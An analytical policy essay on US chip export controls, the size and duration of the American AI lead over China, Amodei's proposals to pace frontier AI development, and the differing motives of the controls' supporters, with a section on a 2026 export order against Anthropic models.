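Controls can also slow China down while the United States is slowing down, and this has a larger effect than adding a month or two to the lead at the start. Measure all progress in months at the normal American pace, and let *s* be China's speed on that scale. The lead then lasts

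*L* / (*s* − *f*) months,

as long as China is moving faster than the United States. Take a lead of six months, with American developers at half speed. If China moves at full speed, the lead lasts 12 months and the delay is six. If controls cut China's speed by a quarter, the lead lasts 24 months and the delay is a full year. If they cut China's speed by half, the two countries move at the same rate and the lead never runs out.

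This gives a rough test of Amodei's hope. Starting from a six-month lead, an extra year requires controls that slow China by a quarter, and two extra years require slowing it by three eighths. That sounds possible for a country so short of chips.

However, the record so far is discouraging. The gap has averaged about seven months since 2023, and recent estimates don't show it growing. If the gap stays the same while the leader works at full speed, the follower must be moving about as fast. So *s* seems to have stayed close to 1 during four years of leaky controls. China might have moved faster without them, but Amodei's plan needs the controls to slow China well below American speed, which they have not yet done.

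Amodei expects tighter controls to widen the lead over three to five years, but he fears a very dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months. Most of the slowdown he wants in the next year would therefore have to use up the existing lead.

### How copying shortens the slowdown

Theft reduces the lead directly. If spies stole the weights of the best American model, China would have it within days, and the United States would be ahead only in its chips, its experience and any models it was still developing. If the United States slowed its AI development to half speed, each month of lead lost to theft would shorten the slowdown by two months.

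Distillation erodes the lead more gradually, by helping Chinese developers progress faster than their shortage of chips should allow. If Americans slowed to half their normal speed, a six-month lead would last 12 months against Chinese developers moving at normal American speed, but only eight if distillation let them move a quarter faster than that.

An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they copy American work, which would help the lead last longer. Nobody knows what share of China's progress comes from American models and methods. If it is half, and American developers drop to half speed, China would eventually drop to three quarters of its current speed, and a six-month lead would last 24 months without any new controls. China's slowdown may take a long time to begin, though, because Chinese developers could first work through the existing American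 advances they don't yet have.

Copying is also hard to stop. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the big companies in both countries stay within a year or so of each other because they learn each other's secrets. Some of this is espionage, but companies also read rivals' papers, talk to their models and hire away their researchers. Very strict security would slow the leader's own research, for example if the government moved researchers to an isolated military base and took away their phones. Such security therefore fits a slowdown better than a race, because the delay is a much smaller drawback for a country that wants to slow down anyway.

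### What Anthropic has slowed so far

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build better AI models), and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

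Anthropic has also taken some steps without waiting for a law. According to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), the company delayed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. It is moving more than 100 employees from core development to safety, alignment and monitoring, and trying out a 14-day waiting period.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and the estimates are medians, with wide uncertainty, from its model of how AI speeds up AI research.

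| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week delay to the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

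Anthropic's voluntary steps would use up a few weeks of the American lead at most, even if every American company copied them. The proposed two-month legal waiting period would use up most of a three-month lead but less than a third of a seven-month one. The later delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up all of the three-month lead unless China slowed down too.

### Whether slowing down helps China

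The most common criticism of the September essay was that it would hand China the lead. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that the president described the whole campaign that way within days, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning is what matters.

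Amodei's rule is meant to answer this, since a country that slows by less than its lead stays ahead. Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz also supports the three chip bills in the defence package, which Amodei endorses in the November essay.

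The rule works only if somebody can measure the lead, and current estimates differ by a factor of two or more. If American companies believed they were six months ahead, they might plan to work at half speed for a year. If the lead were actually three months, China would catch up halfway through that year. The companies could watch Chinese releases and speed up again, but Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models private. The critics have therefore identified a real risk in a long slowdown, but their objection is much weaker against a two-week waiting period.

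Bauschard questions the idea of a single lead, because a country can be ahead in frontier models and behind in robots, factories or the number of people who use AI. A particular advantage matters if it changes what one side can do to the other. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but then pictures Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Amodei worries about both outcomes in the passage that Bauschard quotes. He says that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks, and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoid those risks.

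Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might push Beijing to act while it still can, which seems to me a more serious problem for this plan. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which said that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Visible restraint could reduce this danger, but only if Beijing believed that the United States was widening its lead to slow down. Chinese state media have already described the plan as containment.

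### Who would enforce the pace

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that companies may slow down without anybody asking them to. Anthropic has shown that this is true for small steps. For larger steps, the formula that applies to the lead over China also applies between American companies. A company two weeks ahead of an American rival can work at half speed for only four weeks before it loses its lead, which is why Amodei's second step asks companies to act together with government help.

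The other companies were more willing than one might expect. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) records that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all agreed publicly on the day the essay appeared. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. But public agreement has little effect on a company until a rule prevents it from releasing something.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei, who is proposing the pace, runs the company that is winning the race. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, and the shares have since begun trading. Amodei had likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors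 have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas an evaluator whom a company invites in has no such power.

Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay, where he calls for a law that would make the evaluators compulsory and let the government block releases, and even internal training runs, that pose an unacceptable risk. No such law exists yet, so for now an American slowdown depends on promises between competitors, while the chip controls meant to make it possible are already binding.

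### How advocates of a longer slowdown replied

Lifland calls the November essay a step in the right direction but disagrees with Amodei about how much time alignment needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little about international agreements. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. The arithmetic supports Lifland on the need for a deal, because if developers need five extra years and China keeps going at full speed, no choice of *f* can turn a seven-month lead, or even a two-year one, into five years.

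The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The deal could follow the project's own Plan A or the MIRI team's draft treaty, which the project calls Plan S. The project would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Under Plan B, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China and look for ways to slow China down.

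Plan B is very close to the main plan Amodei proposes, so people who want a long international slowdown can support chip controls for the same reason he does, but as a fallback.

Starting with a full pause would use up the lead as fast as possible. If the lead is three to seven months, negotiators would have only that long before China caught up. The pause might well increase Chinese leaders' trust in the United States, but each month of it would also make racing look more promising to them. Amodei's approach of tightening the controls before talks avoids that problem, but it may reduce the trust that the talks need.

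Mowshowitz is also dissatisfied, but his objection is to Anthropic's own strategy and has little to do with China. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front so that others copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers those practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, and notes that by staying in front Anthropic also pushes others to go faster. On this view, a lead is of very little use if the company that has it mostly uses the time to stay ahead.

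### Amodei's condition for a pause

Amodei answered some of these demands on social media on 6 December. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, makes clear that the pause would have to include China. Amodei thought such a pause was very unlikely, and a long one even less likely, but said people should try for it.

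A week earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements can be reconciled. He called a pause undesirable partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that verifiably binds China removes that reason. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely, still count against a pause that lasts for decades. The MIRI team, by contrast, wants to keep that option open.

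Amodei still prefers a slowdown to a pause. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) summarises his proposal as a combination of national regulation, chip export controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards at AI labs. In an optimistic case, he expects this to give one or two more years for safety work, with a smaller chance of more. He includes chip controls because they would slow development in other countries too.

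This purpose differs from the one he gave in 2024, when he wanted the controls to help democracies gain military superiority. If the controls are meant to slow AI everywhere, delaying China by a month is useful only if American companies also take a month longer. Anthropic's measurable contribution so far is a waiting period that would add about two weeks if it became permanent and its rivals did the same.

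## Where the next decisions divide the supporters

People who want an American lead in AI, a halt to its development, or slower progress at the frontier can all oppose selling a chip to China. But refusing to sell leaves other decisions open, such as what American companies may do with the chips they keep and what China could offer to get some. On most of these, a person's position depends heavily on why they support the controls.

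The table compares five decisions. Positions marked "stated" come from a prominent supporter or a published proposal, and those marked "inferred" are conclusions that follow from the argument. The pacing column is based on Amodei's essays and statements since September 2026.

| Decision | To keep a lead | To prepare a halt | To pace the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap American training runs | No (stated) | Yes, with the same cap for China (stated) | Waiting periods and power to block unsafe models (stated) |
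| Relax chip controls for a verified Chinese commitment | Only if China slows down more than the United States (inferred) | Yes for chips, but equipment needs both countries' consent (stated) | Not during talks (stated), perhaps afterwards (inferred) |
| Accept equal limits on capability | No (inferred) | Yes (stated) | Yes to a verified global pause (stated), doubtful if China may catch up first (inferred) |
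| Build AI infrastructure abroad | Yes, in friendly countries (stated) | Only where inspectors can go (inferred) | Yes, under the same rules as at home (inferred) |
| Respond if China makes enough chips itself | Rely on secrecy and speed (inferred) | Rely on Chinese consent and inspectors (inferred) | Seek a deal, because a lead no longer gives enough time (inferred) |

### Capping American training runs

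Someone who mainly wants the United States to lead China in AI should oppose a cap that binds only American companies, because China would catch up. In September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

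People who want a halt favour a cap that binds both countries, but they disagree about whether American companies should stop before China agrees. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises the idea that a careful company must stop at once, whatever its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together until the nearest company that doesn't is about to overtake them. They would spend the pause on alignment research, then release a superintelligence, hopefully an aligned one. Waiting until the last moment would let them do the research with very advanced AI. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

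Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. But it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and Irving admits that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

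Alexander's fallback also shows how a cap at home interacts with chip controls. Suppose two careful American companies are level, a less careful American company is two months behind them, and a Chinese company is six months behind. If the careful companies stop, they have two months before the other American company draws level. Chip controls that set the Chinese company back another three months don't change that. If a law stops all three American companies, they have six months, or nine with the same chip controls. In this example, the controls give developers time for safety work only if something also restrains the American companies. Politicians who want the controls but reject any restraint at home therefore lose most of the safety benefit.

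Supporters of restraint also disagree about what to limit. The MIRI draft would cap the compute used in a single training run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a cap has to be far below that to slow anyone down, as the draft's is. Amodei would rather let the government block models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development, which would also limit the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

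Amodei has left room for stricter measures. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can test and ground, but wrote that the most powerful systems might become more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. In November, he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Part of his disagreement with MIRI's team is therefore about evidence, and new evidence could narrow it.

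On 7 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing advanced AI models and building data centres at home, and on selling chips to China (Popli, 2026). Her proposal resembles the AI Futures Project's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards, and it would leave negotiators just as little time.

### What China could offer for the chips

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", as he put it in November. If AI is heading for superintelligence, Sullivan and Feldman would go further and tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability", as Brookings quotes them. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, member countries could normally buy AI chips from one another once inspectors were in place.

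Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give a rough idea of how much relaxing the controls would shorten the US lead. If model quality depended only on compute, and compute grew fourfold a year, moving from strict enforcement to the looser policy would shorten the lead by about 11 months if China's chip industry grew slowly, and by about four months if it grew fast.

Suppose that in return for looser controls, both countries verifiably work at half speed for two years, so each makes one year of progress instead of two. This is a bad deal for an American supporter of the controls who cares only about the lead. They give up 4 to 11 months of it and gain nothing, because the United States slows down as much as China. The deal is close to ideal for a supporter who fears misalignment, because it delays both countries' progress toward the danger by a year.

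A deal that offered China rented compute instead of chips might narrow this difference, because China would lose access if it broke its commitment. But Beijing has already kept its companies from getting H200s that they could have owned outright, so it might place little value on compute that Washington could switch off.

### Whether both countries should have the same limit

An equal limit could take two forms. Under a freeze, each country stops where it is, which preserves the American lead. Under a common ceiling, both may develop AI up to the same level, which eventually removes the lead.

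A higher ceiling delays the point at which the leader has to stop, but the lead still disappears. If the United States is six months ahead and the ceiling is 12 months of normal progress above its best models, American companies reach the ceiling after 12 months and Chinese companies after 18, and the two countries are level from then on. Someone who wants a lead would accept a freeze more readily than a ceiling, but a freeze would leave China permanently in second place, which Salib and Goldstein argue it will reject.

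Supporters of pacing therefore face a choice they have so far been able to avoid. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. In December, he backed a truly global and verifiable pause, which could either preserve that lead or set a ceiling that ends it. If China will only sign a ceiling, he will have to give up either the pause or the lead.

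Common testing rules are an easier place to start because they restrict how companies build AI without setting a level at which companies must stop. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes a letter in which Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and 16 other senators asked President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), the senators, all Democrats, also asked him to consider a mutual pause. The first request could attract more support than the second, because someone who wants a US lead over China could support testing rules and reject a pause.

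### Building data centres abroad

In his June essay, Amodei criticised treating AI as a trade policy tool for spreading American technology around the world. Members of his proposed coalition of democracies would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

Under these conditions, a data centre in Japan would be easy to approve, while approval for one in a Gulf monarchy would depend on how strictly the coalition applied its standards. People who want a lead can therefore disagree about the Gulf data centre. Some may see it as a way to keep a wealthy country from buying Chinese technology, and others as a place from which chips could leak to China.

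People who want a halt care about whether inspectors could enter the building and whether the host country might leave the treaty. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. Other countries could build more to serve their own populations. Inspectors would verify the limits much as they verify nuclear agreements, by visiting declared sites and keeping accounts of chips and memory.

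The extra capacity abroad would create a loophole if American or Chinese companies could rent it for training. The limit would have to apply to companies as well as data centres, as in the November rule on remote access, which takes into account where a customer has its headquarters. Slotkin's proposed pause on data centres raises a similar problem, because companies that can't build in Michigan may build in Malaysia. An advocate of a halt would want to combine a domestic pause with limits on exports to third countries. An advocate of a lead would probably welcome the overseas construction if it were in an allied country.

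### If China makes enough chips of its own

A single dangerous training run could defeat a halt, so China would need far fewer chips to do that than to end the American lead.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in June 2026 that compute would probably decide the AI race. He estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. A gap that large would help preserve the American lead, because a Chinese company would need 17 chips to do the work of one. It would be much less useful for enforcing a halt to AI development, since a determined government could pay for the extra chips and electricity if it needed them for only one project.

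If Chinese factories caught up, a ban on selling finished chips would achieve little. People who want a lead would have to rely on keeping algorithms secret and moving faster, which would make them even more hostile to a cap at home. People who want a halt would need Beijing's consent. Amodei's version of pacing would also be hard to carry out, because there might be hardly any lead left to use. He would then have to choose between a deal with China and developing AI at full speed.

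All three groups therefore have a reason to use the chip advantage while it lasts, but for different purposes. Rhodium Group says Anthropic and many hawks both believe the window is short. Hawks would use it to get further ahead, while advocates of a halt would use it to negotiate.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already used export-control powers against an American AI developer. On 12 June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). The order could cover foreign nationals in the United States because US export law can treat giving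 them controlled technology as an export.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. The Trump administration had not enforced the diffusion rule's control on model weights.

The reasons for the order remain disputed. The government acted after another company reported that it had got around Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models could do the same things. A single-source report said the government acted because officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. BIS issued the order in an unpublished letter, so outsiders could not check its scope or reasoning. The government lifted the order after twenty days, by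 Parekh's count, and restricted OpenAI's models too.

Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government might have been applying. It could restrict only models that let an adversary do much more than other available models already allow, which would keep controls rare. Or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if similar models are easy to get. The second standard could cover nearly every frontier model, and it is easier to apply because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do. The chip rules at least give exporters a published performance threshold, whereas Anthropic had no published standard for what would trigger an order.

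For people who want to halt AI development, the order is evidence that Washington can take leading American models off the market almost overnight without a new law. But it restricted who could use finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using both models. The order was therefore better suited to keeping technology from foreigners than to halting its development.

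Amodei asked for government power to block unsafe models, but he wanted outside testing to come first, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Days later, the administration acted through a private letter with disputed reasons, which gave Anthropic very little of this. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the similarity when they write that the administration used exactly the authority Amodei had endorsed. Supporters of pacing can favour a power to block models and still object to how the government used its power in this case.

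The order also worried people who want foreign customers to rely on American AI. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Neither company could have trained its model in response to the order, but both could use the order in their marketing. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the order made European and Asian customers look for less erratic suppliers. Lewis also rejects the idea that AI is an existential threat, so his objection would apply to most controls that safety advocates want on models.

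Graylin and Rosenwasser add that a ban on foreign nationals could bar most engineers at American labs from their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad. The share affected would be smaller, since many of them have become citizens or permanent residents. Even so, a long ban could have slowed the companies whose lead the government was trying to protect.

### Two theories of how such coalitions work

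In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases in which people agree on a result but not on the theory behind it. For example, three people might all want to protect endangered species, one because she believes people have duties to nature, another because he cares about stable ecosystems, and the third because she hopes rare plants will yield medicines. Sunstein thought such agreements helped people with deep disagreements live together, because nobody has to give up a basic belief and everyone can keep quiet about reasons that would start an argument. When people can't settle a particular question, they may have to turn to more general reasons, which reveals their disagreement.

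This suggests that supporters of chip controls can probably cooperate on particular chips and bills. Their agreement will probably weaken when a decision, such as one about equal limits or the return of chips to China, forces them to say what the controls are for.

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed a less flattering account in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Yandle argued that regulation often has both kinds of supporter, and that those who profit care about its details.

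On this account, the Baptists are people who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that gain when Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Yandle's theory predicts that the companies will support controls on China and oppose rules that restrict their own work. It also predicts that the details of the controls will suit American business.

### How the supporters have behaved

Most prominent opponents of the H200 sales objected on grounds of national power. Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts" and "literally handing away our advantage", according to Brookings. When the administration eased chip controls earlier in 2025, security experts and former officials from the first Trump administration wrote to the commerce secretary, warning of a threat to the country's "economic and military edge in artificial intelligence" (Phenomenal World, 2025). Chhabra, testifying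 for Anthropic shortly before the H200 decision, also criticised the Biden administration for not acting decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead.

These objections fit Sunstein's account. Former Biden and Trump officials and an AI company made nearly the same case without needing to mention alignment.

Support for the 2026 bills follows a similar pattern. Amodei endorsed the MATCH and AI Overwatch Acts in June, five months before he backed all three chip bills. But the substantial financial backing he promised that June was for legislative proposals on model testing and job losses. PauseAI's main requests at its 2026 conference did not include a chip bill. People who want a halt have probably gained from these bills, but they don't seem to have done much of the lobbying.

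The strongest test of Sunstein's account came after September, when Amodei said openly that he wanted the controls to make a slowdown possible. President Trump and Speaker Johnson rejected the slowdown within days. But the administration still tightened the rules on rented compute in November, and congressional leaders agreed in December to add the three chip bills to the defence package. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule. Amodei and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had ruled out a pause, could therefore support the same restriction while disagreeing publicly about what should follow it.

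The evidence for Yandle's account is mixed. The January 2026 rule gives American customers priority for chips, which benefits AI companies and cloud providers whether or not it makes anyone safer. But Nvidia, the company with the most money directly at stake, has opposed tighter controls, so businesses are not united in supporting them.

Anthropic could have both moral and commercial reasons to support export controls. In January 2026 Amodei said the company had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, it had little to gain from weaker Chinese competition at the time. Its commercial incentive may have grown since then. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, compared with under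 2% of all traffic in late 2024. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen, told Global Times that a company also becomes more valuable when people see its technology as decisive for national security.

Anthropic, however, has asked for rules that would restrict its own models, and kept asking for tighter chip controls after the government had used the same body of law against it. A cynic could answer that rich companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones. Anthropic's response to a treaty that slowed American companies and let China buy chips again would be a better test of its motives, because a company that supported the controls mainly for profit would have strong reason to oppose such a treaty.

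No major AI safety group appears to have publicly withdrawn its support for the controls. This is limited evidence of unity, because the groups that want a halt had seldom clearly endorsed today's rules. Some individuals who want a pause already oppose the controls because of the damage to trust. If the coalition splits, the pause camp may put its effort elsewhere without formally breaking away.

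### Whether hawks would accept a treaty

China hawks are the supporters most likely to leave if controls become part of a deal. They want to restrict chips partly because of weapons and surveillance, and a treaty that stopped the training of new frontier models would not address those concerns. China could use returned chips to run existing models for its army or police without breaking the treaty. Hawks can therefore oppose returning chips even if inspections work perfectly.

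Some hawks may be more flexible. According to Phenomenal World, when the administration eased the controls in 2025, hawks explained the move by saying it must be seeking concessions from Beijing. They could at least imagine trading chips for something. But a trade concession helps only the United States, while an equal limit on AI would also bind American companies.

A formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 voted. Seventeen senators signed the September letter asking Trump to consider a mutual pause. Others might vote for a finished agreement, and Democrats have since swept the midterm elections, but 34 hawks could still defeat a treaty. The president could make some agreements without the Senate, although he might still need Congress to lift restrictions it had written into law.

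Democrats have not had to choose between the two policies. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that in the week of the September letter, Senate Democrats were also pressing Trump on chip controls before he met Xi. A senator can support both policies until China offers to accept a pause in return for chips.

Negotiators could try to keep the hawks' support by leaving the chip controls in place and offering China something else, such as limits on American developers or access to older American models. Such a deal would require China to trust the United States somewhat more than one that lifted the controls, so it would be harder to reach, but not impossible.
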